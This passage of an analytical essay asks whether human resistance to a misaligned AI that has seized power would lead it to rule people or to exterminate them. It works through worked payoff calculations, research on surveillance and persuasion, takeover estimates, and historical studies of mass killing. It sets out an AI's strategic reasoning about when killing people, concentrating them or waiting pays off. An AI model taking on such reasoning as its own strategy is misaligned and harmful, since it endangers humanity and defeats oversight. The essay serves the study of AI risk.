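MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) also suggests that AI agents could give one unskilled worker the capabilities of a team of trained intelligence analysts. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* describes governments following people across borders, often at lower cost, though it acknowledges that much of what is known about this is incomplete. An AI that seized power could also take over surveillance equipment that others had paid for. Schneier's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025) quotes a summary of a report on China's AI systems that calls the country the world's largest exporter of AI-powered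 surveillance technology.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI surveillance often fails to identify the right people. Real dissidents are rare, so most of the people flagged by even an accurate system are innocent. If one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system is 99 percent accurate, then among a million people it flags 99 of the 100 real threats and also 9,999 harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and that frightened citizens feign loyalty, so greater intimidation makes the ruler's data less reliable. In Iran, AI-equipped street cameras failed to make women comply with the dress code, and they did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition.

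Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events seems too strong. If the AI ran a second, independent check on everyone it had flagged, about 98 real threats and 100 harmless people would remain, and after a third check about 97 and 1. Human security services lack the resources to investigate everyone three times, but an AI with many copies of itself might be able to. The checks would have to be independent, though, and a man who buys old computers because he likes repairing them could look suspicious to all three. Each extra check also lets a few more real plotters through, which an ordinary dictator could tolerate but an AI guarding against a rival might not.

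In controlled experiments on persuasion, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three studies, a persuader argued for a British policy position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the two studies with debaters, AI moved people by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. The strongest human group, elite debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them, moved people by 9.7 points more. In a fourth study, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did.

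The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered again had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, so an AI ruler would have to keep talking to people to maintain it. The participants were also volunteers in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and conversation can't persuade people who refuse to take part. A shift of a few points on a policy question is also a much smaller change than accepting permanent rule by a machine. Still, an AI that controlled people's phones and news could repeat the conversation daily, which no experiment has tried.

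If automation lets an AI control people with fewer resources, resistance is less likely to make subjugation worth less to it than extermination, but the effect is smaller than one might expect. In the earlier worked example, the prepared population left the AI a 75 percent chance of ruling successfully, and the need to monitor people reduced the value of subjugation by 10 points. Without that reduction, subjugation would be worth 76.5 points, still below the 80 the AI expected from extermination, because it would still have a 25 percent chance of failure. The AI would switch back to subjugation only if its chance of success were at least 78 percent without the 10-point reduction, or 88 percent with it. Automation therefore protects people from reverse displacement mainly if it makes control more reliable, and there is less evidence for that than for a reduction in the resources control requires.

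### Would an AI that could defeat humanity find control easy?

People with radios and tinned food would hardly hinder an AI that could defeat every army on Earth, provided it also had the resources to run the several superintelligent police per human mentioned in the first section.

The objection is less convincing for an AI that has only just won. It might have won through surprise, control of a few networks and the cooperation of some frightened officials, without gaining a presence in every street. Suppose it can run 300 million copies of itself, each about as capable as a skilled person. That is about one copy for every 27 people, which is ample for reading messages and analysing purchases. But it may have only a few hundred thousand robots, and a copy without a body can't open a basement door. Resistance makes control harder to the extent that it forces the AI to do physical work instead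 of thinking work, for which it has plenty of capacity. Moving a conversation off the network does this, but posting coded jokes on a platform the AI controls probably doesn't.

The shortage would not last, since an AI that controls factories can build robots. If its yearly risk of being overthrown stayed at 1 percent, it would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving fifty years. If the risk began at 1 percent and halved every year, it would have about a 98 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. In the second case, nearly all the danger from people falls in the first few years, and an AI that foresaw this might tolerate an imperfect occupation that used a lot of resources until it had enough robot police. It could also wait out some forms of resistance, such as a six-month stockpile of food.

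An AI that expects a rival within those same few years has less reason to wait. It would weigh a temporary but serious risk against what it would lose by killing people now to end that risk. A patient AI would then have more reason to kill, because it places more value on the long future it could lose.

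## What killing humanity would cost the AI, and when that cost does not decide

In the worked example, the AI had an 80 percent chance of securing itself by killing people and lost nothing by doing so. Neither assumption came from evidence. If killing everyone is harder than the example assumes, or if the AI would lose something useful that living people do for it, people can resist more before the AI would prefer killing them to ruling them. Some AIs might also kill or spare people for reasons unrelated to how hard people are to rule, in which case resistance would not affect the choice.

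### How hard it is to kill everyone

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill everyone and leaves aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change.

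They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild the species. They could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate, extreme heating of the planet, but either would be immensely hard to carry out. None of the scenarios could happen by accident.

Much of the difficulty of exterminating humanity comes from killing the last survivors. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, so the AI would need some other way to reach them.

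If isolated groups survived a pandemic, the AI would still have to search for them, which weakens premise 4. The earlier example of people hiding in basements assumed that a pandemic would make searching unnecessary. In the worked example, the first round of measures left the AI's chance of successful extermination at 80 percent. If the same measures also reduced that chance below 66.5 percent, the AI would still prefer subjugation.

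An AI that only wants security doesn't have to kill everyone. If 800,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 2 percent a year, they would take about 465 years to reach eight billion, and the AI could spend those centuries looking for them. Survivors would threaten it mainly if they had working computers, a power supply and the skills to use them, or if they could sabotage something it couldn't replace. RAND's standard of complete extinction therefore probably overstates how many people the AI would need to kill.

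The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related criticism of RAND in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that those who take power by force seldom kill all their subjects, because they only need to show enough strength and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000.

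The example shows how few deaths it can take to end organised resistance when a government can surrender and its army obeys. It is less informative about how hard the country was to rule during the five years of German occupation that followed. Germany also did not have to fear that forty Dutch engineers would build something capable of destroying it. An AI worried about a rival would gain less from such a surrender.

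The Observatory adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and as slowly as it liked. In the two-stage version of the model, the AI turned to killing after failing to rule, but here it would do so after succeeding. People who prevented subjugation would also keep the AI out of the position from which it could most easily kill them. Treating ruling and killing as a one-off choice leaves out this point in favour of resistance.

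### An AI that still depends on people

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail unless the AI did four things: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. The AI couldn't rely on the collapse of society to kill everyone, because killing the survivors would take further action.

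Today's systems fall well short of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as saying that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems, among other things. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

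Suppose a future AI has seized power while human technicians still run most of its power stations and chip factories. Killing people would cut its output by 90 percent for six years, until it had built enough robots to replace them. If the AI values next year's output at 99 percent of this year's, it would lose about 5 percent of the total value of secure power. In the worked example, extermination was worth 13.5 percentage points more than subjugation once people had taken measures against control, so this AI would kill them. It would keep them alive only if replacing human workers took more than about 16 years. An AI that values next year's output at 90 percent of this year's would lose about 42 percent from the same six-year disruption, so it would keep people alive.

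The risk of not surviving those six years matters more to a patient AI. If its data centres had a 20 percent chance of failing before robots could maintain them, its chance of successful extermination would fall from 80 to 64 percent. Extermination would then be worth slightly less than subjugation.

This protection lasts only as long as the AI depends on human workers. The AI is most likely to need them in the first few years, which is also when hiding and encryption burden it most, because it has few robots to search basements. Reverse displacement can happen only if the AI has enough robots to do without people but too few to police them.

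How long that period lasts depends on how much the AI needs to run. If it needs something like the whole modern economy, including mines, shipping and chip factories, it might have to build so many robots to replace people that it could police everyone by the time it no longer needed them. If it needs only a few well-stocked data centres and their power stations, it could become independent of people long before it could police them all.

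### What a ruler gives up by killing its subjects

In the calculation above, the AI would soon replace human labour. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that continues to benefit from that labour. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory benefits from its prosperity, and so takes a share each year instead of plundering everything at once.

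In Thompson's model, a superintelligent AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans produce. It cares nothing for their welfare, they are too weak to punish it, and they have nowhere to flee. It can either tax them or take everything they have. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything.
- *T* is what it gets every year if it taxes people, leaving them enough to have a reason to keep producing.
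- *s* is what it gets in each later year after taking everything, when people have little reason to produce. (This is a payoff to the AI and has no connection with the *s* used earlier for the harm of subjugation.)
- *δ* is how much the AI values next year relative to this year, between 0 and 1.

Taxing forever is worth T / (1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI therefore does at least as well by taxing when

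δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gains this year by taking everything instead of taxing. The left side is the fall in its takings after the first year, discounted by one year.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, an AI that takes everything gets 100 this year, 60 more than it would get by taxing, but its takings then fall by 90, to 10 a year. It taxes if δ is at least two-thirds. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110.

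Thompson expects that a superintelligent AI would be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and would therefore rule as a "rational autocrat". Even if it enslaved people, he argues, a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what its slaves produced over time. He also warns that an AI designed to care only about the short term would have more reason to plunder if it gained power. As discussed earlier, such an AI would also be less likely to attempt a takeover, so this design might make takeovers less common but more harmful.

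Thompson doesn't model extermination separately, but it resembles taking everything from people who then produce nothing. Setting s to 0 lowers the required patience in the example from about 0.67 to 0.6, so an AI that relies on people for zinc has a stronger reason not to kill them than not to take everything they have.

The weak point is the assumption that T is greater than s. Suppose robots could use the same land and equipment to produce 60 units of zinc a year after the people were gone. The later payoff s would be 60, more than the 40 the AI gets from taxing. The left side of the condition could never exceed 40, while the right side would still be 60, so even a perfectly patient AI would take everything. Patience protects people if their work will always be worth more to the AI than whatever could replace it, but it makes them less safe if they are useful only until the robots are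 ready, as in the six-year example.

Thompson replies in a footnote that even an AI better than people at everything could gain from their work because of *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Suppose an hour of the AI's effort could yield either 1,000 kilograms of zinc or a machine design worth 5,000 kilograms of zinc, while an hour of a person's effort yields 1 kilogram of zinc. Each kilogram that people make frees the AI to do design work worth 5 kilograms, so the AI does better to leave the zinc to them.

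That reply explains why an AI would use the labour of people who already exist and take no resources to keep. But people need food, land and energy. If the resources that support one worker could instead run a robot that makes 30 kilograms an hour, the AI loses 29 kilograms an hour by keeping the person. Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. He notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the horses no longer needed for work survive because some people like them.

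Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal, and that people harmed as a side effect of its activities might be able to pay it to stop. It is unclear who would make the AI keep such a bargain, or what people could pay with, since it doesn't need their output.

His model differs most from the argument about reverse displacement in how it treats refusal to work. In one version, the AI has only one chance to take from people. They respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, so the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. It pays if it is patient enough and otherwise ignores them.

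An AI can safely ignore people only if they pose no threat to it, and Thompson's model leaves out any such threat. If people might build a rival, an idle population that the AI couldn't watch would give it a reason to kill them. In the worked example, suppose human work were worth 25 points to the AI instead of 2. Subjugating the prepared population would then be worth 83.75, compared with 80 for extermination, so the AI would choose subjugation. A permanent general strike that cut the value of human work to zero would reduce the value of subjugation to 65, and the AI would switch to extermination. But if it thought better terms would end the strike, it would have a reason to negotiate first, which is the result Thompson expects.

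### Deaths that do not depend on the cost of control

An AI might also kill people it could easily rule. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research divide his estimate of deaths after a takeover by cause, which gives a rough idea of how far resistance could affect the number of deaths.

| Cause of death | Share of people expected to die | Chance of extinction | Depends on how hard people are to rule? |
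|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% | 15% | Mostly no |
| An active wish to kill | No figure given (8% chance of many deaths) | 4% | No |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% | 5% | Yes |
| All causes | About 50% | About 25% | Partly |

The causes overlap, so the rows don't add up exactly. Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He also counts changes to a person's mind that are as bad as death, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI, as deaths. Some extreme forms of control by manipulation therefore appear in his figures as deaths.

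His estimate for industrial expansion starts from the view that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to accept that loss. If it does, he gives perhaps a 20 percent chance that the motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or is racing other AIs. After adjusting for AIs that care a good deal about people and for those that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

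How difficult people are to rule has little bearing on any of this, with one exception. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might destroy the biosphere but keep them alive in a shelter. Anyone it couldn't find, or who refused to go in, would presumably die outside.

Reverse displacement would mainly affect deaths from the takeover itself. If the three chances of extinction are independent, they combine to about 22 percent, close to Greenblatt's rounded total. If resistance doubled the chance of extinction from the takeover, from 5 to 10 percent, the total would rise to about 27 percent. Resistance would have to raise that chance to almost 40 percent to make extinction more likely than not. Greenblatt expects most deaths from takeover to occur in outcomes short of extinction, so on his view resistance would more likely lead an AI to kill a larger fraction of people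 and rule the rest.

Greenblatt doubts that mass killing would usually help an AI take over. In reply to critics, he argues that if an AI gained power gradually, killing many people early would only provoke a stronger response, and by the end the AI would have little need to kill them. He also asks how much killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent would improve an AI's chances.

In the discussion under Soares's essay, Christiano considers a war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner gains almost nothing for AIs as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share than its rivals. That AI might lose its advantage if it delayed even briefly for people's sake. Thompson is more hopeful about rivalry because he imagines AIs competing for productive people, who could flee an AI that took too much from them. Whether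 rivalry protects people therefore depends on whether AIs still value what people produce enough to compete for it.

One response to Greenblatt puts little probability on his middle range of outcomes. It gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligent AI causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. It puts expected deaths at about 89 percent of people if AI takes over.

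The 89 percent figure fits the others if takeover happens only in the 37 percent of cases where more than 1 percent of people die, and if about half of people die in the intermediate cases. Almost all the low-death outcomes would then be cases without a takeover. Reverse displacement would replace a quiet subjugation in which most people survive, but that outcome hardly appears in this forecast, partly because of the all-or-nothing resistance described in the first section. On this view, displacement would happen during the takeover whether or not people had prepared, so encryption or stored food would change little.

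The forecaster also argues that societies limit damage until their defences fail, and that deaths then rise suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals or a defeated army can no longer protect civilians from massacre. This is plausible if the AI keeps attacking after it has won. But although collapse makes people easier to kill, whether they die still depends on what the victor wants. After the Netherlands surrendered in 1940, most of its people survived the occupation because Germany didn't try to kill them all.

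A comparison with air accidents supports the forecast even less. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This is because few combinations of speed and angle kill about half the passengers. The forecaster likewise expects few combinations of AI ability and intention to kill about half of humanity. But air accidents have no equivalent of surrender. An AI that killed only until resistance ended could stop after killing any fraction of humanity, depending on when people gave up.

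The last reason is that an AI might not weigh what it would lose by killing people. The forecaster notes that when present systems defy people, they often seem to have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and thinks a future AI might turn to killing in the same way, even if it would lose a great deal. Making people easier or harder to rule wouldn't necessarily change whether such an AI tried to kill them.

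### Would an AI spare people it had no use for?

Soares thinks an AI completely indifferent to people would use the energy in living things even though the sun supplies far more, because it could take both. He recalls, without having checked recently, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. Such an AI would take the energy in living things as long as it gained more than it used to collect it.

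Christiano replies that the gain from killing people is so small that almost any preference would outweigh it. He guesses that it would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks nobody can be confident that an AI wouldn't care even that much about the civilisation that created it. A slight wish for people to be gone could also lead an AI to kill them.

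Soares says he meant his essay to cover only an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but doubts that this would save actual people. A human who wanted to preserve nature might also want to end wild animals' suffering, and could change nature so much that little of the original remained. An AI that was slightly fond of people might likewise replace them with something it liked better.

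Another objection is that an AI that cares slightly about people need not give them even a small share of its resources. Someone who mildly likes bus rides but greatly prefers trains will take the train every time if both go to the same place. Likewise, an AI that prefers one more galaxy to a living Earth will choose the galaxy, even if it would add only a tiny fraction to the AI's wealth. Greenblatt answers that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up around a billionth of one's resources, however rich one is, and that people often care in this way. He suggests that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

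An AI that did not care about people at all might still spare them in order to trade with someone else. It might expect to meet an alien civilisation that would trade for living humans, or at least for recordings of their brains. It might also cooperate with distant parties it could never contact, because it expected them to reason in the same way. This is known as *acausal trade*. Christiano adds that humans who survived elsewhere might simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI unsure whether it was in such a simulation would have a small reason to spare people.

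Soares accepts that selling stored brain states to aliens is plausible, but has found the arguments for cooperation with distant parties unconvincing. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would have any of these motives, against Greenblatt's 85 percent. Most of the commenter's estimate comes from trade with aliens, and only about 1 percent from preferences acquired in training. The two estimates differ mostly because they depend on guesses about minds that don't exist yet. In a comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI in power would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later reduced it to about 20 percent.

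Greenblatt may be right about slight concern, but he does not expect it to prevent many deaths from the takeover itself. In the worked example, the AI would have to value human survival at more than 13.5 percent of secure power to keep ruling the prepared population. Greenblatt puts the chance of a "large" motive at about 30 percent, but he counts anything above one part in a thousand as large, so such a motive could add as little as 0.1 points.

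A much stronger AI could rule people so easily that the difference to it between ruling and killing them might shrink to a billionth of the total, and even slight concern for them would be enough to save them. Slight concern is therefore most likely to restrain the AIs that resistance was least likely to affect anyway.

Deaths from industrial expansion also reduce what people lose through reverse displacement. On the earlier assumption that subjugation is half as bad as extermination, measures against control do more good than harm only if they deter at least 44 percent of AIs. If 30 percent of subjugated people later died because of expansion, and life under the AI were half as bad as death for the rest, subjugation would be 65 percent as bad as extermination. The required share would then fall to about 27 percent.

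If more than about 78 percent of subjugated people would die later, the measures would do more good than harm even if they deterred no AI, because they would still make takeover less likely to succeed. Soares's view implies that nearly everyone would die, so on that view provoking extermination would add few deaths. This calculation treats a death under AI rule as equally bad whenever it comes, although someone who lived another forty years before the oceans boiled would lose much less than someone killed in the takeover.

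## Mass killing by governments that could not monitor or control a population

Human governments have faced a similar choice between ruling people who resist and killing them. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) cites a count of 50 mass killings since the Second World War, in which between 12 and 25 million civilians died. Such counts usually include only episodes with at least 50,000 deliberate civilian deaths. The paper models when a government would kill civilians out of calculation, even if hatred or ideology also motivated it. The result resembles reverse displacement, because a rule that protects a defeated group from exploitation can give the victor a reason to kill the group's members.

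### Sharing with the losers or killing them

In the model, two groups compete for control of a government, and the winner divides the government's revenue. Some comes from taxing everybody's work. The rest comes from natural resources such as oil, and would continue even if part of the population died. The winner would like to keep everything, but it must give the losers a minimum share, either because they might rebel again or because foreign governments insist on fair treatment.

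Let λ be the fraction of a proportional share that the losers must get. If they make up 40 percent of the population and λ is 0.5, they must get at least 20 percent of the revenue. Let μ be the fraction of revenue that comes from taxing work. If total revenue is G and the losers are a fraction n of the population, the winner keeps

- G(1 − λn) if it spares them
- G(1 − μn) if it kills them all.

In the second case, the winner no longer shares with anyone, but it loses the tax on the losers' work. It therefore gains from killing all the losers only if λ is greater than μ.

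Suppose there are 60 million winners and 40 million losers, and the government collects 80 from tax and 20 from oil, so μ is 0.8.

| λ | Winner's revenue if it spares the losers | Winner's revenue if it kills them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 68 |

In the bottom row, the winner cannot take as much from the losers while they are alive as it can in the top row. The losers are no easier to kill, and the winner's hatred of them is no greater.

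Esteban and colleagues also find that the winner kills either nobody or as many people as it can. The winner loses the same amount of tax with each death, but later deaths free up more of the oil money than early ones. At λ = 0.85, the winner gets 66 if it kills nobody and slightly less if it kills 10 million of the losers. It breaks even at 15 million deaths and gets 68 if it kills all 40 million. If foreign armies would stop the killing before it reached 15 million, the winner does best not to start. Esteban and colleagues conclude that outsiders who can't do both at once should tighten the limit on killing before they demand fairer shares. The order was the same in the worked example of the AI's choice, where measures against killing were safe to take first and measures against control were not.

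The example can be extended to hiding income from the state, which, unlike fair treatment, is an anti-control measure. At λ = 0.75, the winner gets 70 by sparing the losers and 68 by killing them, so it spares them. If the losers hide half their income, for instance by dealing in cash, tax revenue falls from 80 to 64. The winner then gets only 58.8 by sparing them, less than the 68 it still gets by killing them.

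An AI that lived off human labour, like the one in Thompson's model, would have a high μ and a strong reason to keep people alive. An AI with enough robots would have a μ of 0. It would gain from killing people as soon as it had to give them anything, so making them harder to rule would not affect the choice. This extreme result depends on leaving out every disadvantage of killing except lost production, as Esteban and colleagues do. If those other disadvantages were included, an AI that ruled all of humanity and had a revenue of 100 might lose 10 by killing everyone. It would then spare people if they could force it to give them 5 percent of its revenue, but kill them if they could force it to give them 15 percent.

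The model supports the last step of the argument, in which a ruler switches to killing people when they become less rewarding to rule. It is much less informative about the wish for security, because the winner in the model kills to collect more money, and the threat of rebellion matters only because it forces the winner to share. Esteban and colleagues mention that killing the losers would also reduce the number of people who could rebel later, but they leave this effect for future work. Adding it would give the winner another reason to kill, one closer to the AI's.

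### What the data confirm

Esteban and colleagues tested parts of the model on country data from 1960 to 2007. Mass killing was more likely in countries with larger oil production or reserves relative to their economies, in every version of the analysis that included these measures. Between 1996 and 2000, an ethnic minority was more likely to suffer massacres if oil and gas lay under more of its territory, and if it was poorer relative to the rest of the country. Both results are consistent with a government that wants the resources and would lose little tax revenue by killing the people who live there.

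The prediction about λ, which is the one that matters for reverse displacement, has weaker support. Because λ can't be observed directly, Esteban and colleagues used recent moves towards democracy as a stand-in. These had no statistically significant effect on mass killing, and in one version the estimate was slightly negative. They were associated with more refugees, which counts in the model's favour because a government can also get rid of people by driving them out. But the effect was small: one extra point on a 21-point democracy scale was associated with about 260 to 480 more refugees the following year, compared with about 26,000 to 33,000 more for a civil war. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015), the journal version, still includes limits on how unequally a ruler can share revenue among the predicted causes of mass killing, but the result it highlights as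 confirmed is again the role of oil, gas and diamonds.

The main illustration is Sudan's Darfur region. By 2003, Sudan was becoming a significant oil producer, peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, and foreign governments looked unlikely to intervene quickly. Government-backed militias then killed between 70,000 and 400,000 people and displaced about 1.8 million, in a region of 6.5 million. These events fit a rising λ and a low μ, but they also fit simpler explanations, because rebels in Darfur had taken up arms in 2003.

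Esteban and colleagues also suggest that the killing of Native Americans stopped only when the tribes accepted, or had to accept, discrimination on reservations, which in the model is a fall in λ. If so, the tribes' submission ended killing that their resistance had prolonged. Esteban and colleagues leave this to separate research, and none of their data bear on it.

They also report that between 1960 and 2000, 50 of 152 civil wars involved mass killing, while none of 23 wars between states did. They argue that this is because the two sides in a civil war must go on sharing a government afterwards, so the number of survivors on the losing side affects what the winner gets. After a war between states, each government can usually go back to its own territory and revenue. An AI that had seized the world would be more like the winner of a civil war, because it would have to live alongside the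 people it had defeated and would have no separate territory to return to.

### Civilians who support guerrillas

Wars against guerrillas are more direct evidence on whether people who are hard to control are in more danger. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined mass killing in 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. The title alludes to Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in. Guerrillas get food, shelter and information from civilians, so an army that can't find the guerrillas can attack the civilians instead.

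Valentino and colleagues found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when civilians actively supported the guerrillas or when the guerrillas posed a major military threat to the government. These findings somewhat support premise 4, because guerrilla methods protect fighters from an army far better than they protect villages. They also support the assumption that rulers are more willing to kill when they fear for their own survival.

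Heavy civilian support for guerrillas may, however, be a result of massacres as well as a cause. Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), endorses the observation that people often join an insurgency to save their lives, whatever they think of its ideals. The model of Esteban and colleagues has a similar feedback, in which a group that expects to be massacred if it loses fights harder from the start.

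A data set of wars also can't show how many attacks resistance prevented. Suppose 100 governments each consider seizing control of a region. If the people there are unprepared, all 100 attack and 25 commit mass killings. If the people are known to be ready for guerrilla war, 40 governments leave them alone, 60 attack and 20 commit mass killings. Preparing for guerrilla war would therefore prevent five mass killings and spare 40 regions an attack. But a researcher who studied only the wars would find mass killing in 25 percent of those against unprepared people and 33 percent of those against prepared people, and might conclude that preparing was dangerous. In the earlier calculations, whether resistance is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of attackers it deters, and the study of 147 wars can't measure that share.

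Mass killing can also occur without resistance. Esteban and colleagues point to Cambodia, Stalin's Soviet Union and China during the Cultural Revolution, where governments killed huge numbers of people without facing armed rebellion. Staying unarmed and visible did not protect the victims. These cases correspond to an AI that would kill even a population it could easily rule.

Looking only at the period after 1945 leaves out most colonial wars, in which the attacker was often far stronger and had little regard for the people it fought. *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of what researchers miss by ignoring colonial violence, introduces a data set of 193 such wars from 1816 to 2003. It raises the possibility that settlers made these wars worse by competing with local people for land and labour. Settlers who wanted the land without its inhabitants are a closer match than most modern governments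 for an AI that wants energy and minerals.

### Not knowing whom to kill

Armies fighting guerrillas often can't tell them from anyone else, which Kalyvas calls the *identification problem*. The CIA estimated that American and allied forces made contact with insurgents in fewer than 1 percent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968. In 1993, Britain's domestic intelligence service disclosed that it was spending 44 percent of its budget on the IRA, which had around 600 fighters. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants remained there, but that the government still needed half a million men because nobody knew who the militants were.

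Killing everyone in a rebellious village takes much less information than finding the rebels in it. Kalyvas therefore expects governments to kill indiscriminately mainly where they have little control and few informers, and where their opponents are too weak to protect the population. He expects a government with strong but incomplete control to kill selectively, because people tell it who the rebels are, and one with complete control to have little need to kill. In his study of the Greek civil war of the 1940s, evidence from villages in the Argolid, a region in the south of the country, broadly supported his predictions about selective violence.

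This is probably the closest human parallel to premise 4. When a government can't identify individuals, bombing them together is easier than policing them one by one. The parallel also suggests that hiding is most dangerous for people no one else can defend.

Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate killing usually backfires because obedience no longer makes people safer (as with the AI's threats in the section on control), but joining the guerrillas might. Most armed groups eventually learn this and turn to selective violence.

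Researchers disagree about how often indiscriminate violence backfires. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes argues that governments have sometimes defeated insurgencies with it, using the British campaign in the Second Anglo-Boer War of 1899 to 1902 as his case. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* describes the evidence as contradictory, since many studies find that indiscriminate violence harms the side that uses it, but others find that it can help. It adds that no theory yet explains when the coercive effect outweighs the backlash.

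How much an AI would have to fear from backlash would depend on how many people it could kill. Backlash comes from survivors, so a government that can kill only a tenth of a population has to worry about the other nine-tenths. An AI that could kill nearly everyone at once would have much less to fear from survivors. But if its attempt failed halfway, it would face billions of people with no reason left to surrender. Human experience of backlash is therefore a fair guide only to a partial extermination.

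The Boer War also shows an option between ruling people where they live and killing them, which is to move them. British troops burned farms and moved Boer families into camps to cut the guerrillas off from food and information. Tens of thousands died in the camps, mostly of disease. The policy also made the rest of the population much easier to watch. An AI that couldn't search millions of basements might similarly order everyone into a few guarded cities and attack only what remained outside.

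### Surveillance and killing in Syria

If a lack of information makes governments kill indiscriminately, a government that can read people's messages should kill more selectively. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) tested this on the Syrian civil war. The Syrian government controlled access to the internet, so it faced a trade-off between watching its opponents online and stopping them from organising there (see the section on control). Gohdes expected surveillance to help the government most in areas it did not fully control.

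An early version of the work, presented as *Information Control & State Repression* (Gohdes, 2014), drew on a database of 191,369 documented killings between March 2011 and April 2014. Gohdes used machine learning to sort about 60,000 records into two types. Mentions of arrest, torture, execution or bound hands suggested a targeted killing, while mentions of shelling, bombing or a child victim suggested an untargeted one. She then compared the results with internet access in Syria's 14 provinces from June 2013. About one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access.

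A drop in the targeted share of killings from 25 to 10 percent could mean that untargeted killings tripled while targeted killings stayed constant, or that the government killed as many people as before but chose them less carefully. Gohdes's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title as her later book, *Repression in the Digital Age*, provides some evidence that the total rose. It finds significantly more state violence during internet shutdowns, above all where opposition groups were actively fighting government forces.

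The 2020 article reports the same pattern, with more targeted repression where internet access was higher and more indiscriminate violence where access was limited. This supports the part of premise 4 about information. A ruler that can no longer monitor its opponents, but still wants to fight them, turns to methods that don't require knowing who they are.

Gohdes's study is much weaker evidence that people endanger themselves by hiding. The Syrian government itself cut the internet, and it may have done so because it was about to attack. Shelling also damages cables and happens mostly in places the government doesn't hold, so poor internet access and indiscriminate killing could both result from a lack of territorial control. A better test, which Gohdes's data don't allow, would compare similar neighbourhoods in which some people had switched to encrypted messages and others had not, while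 the government left the network alone.

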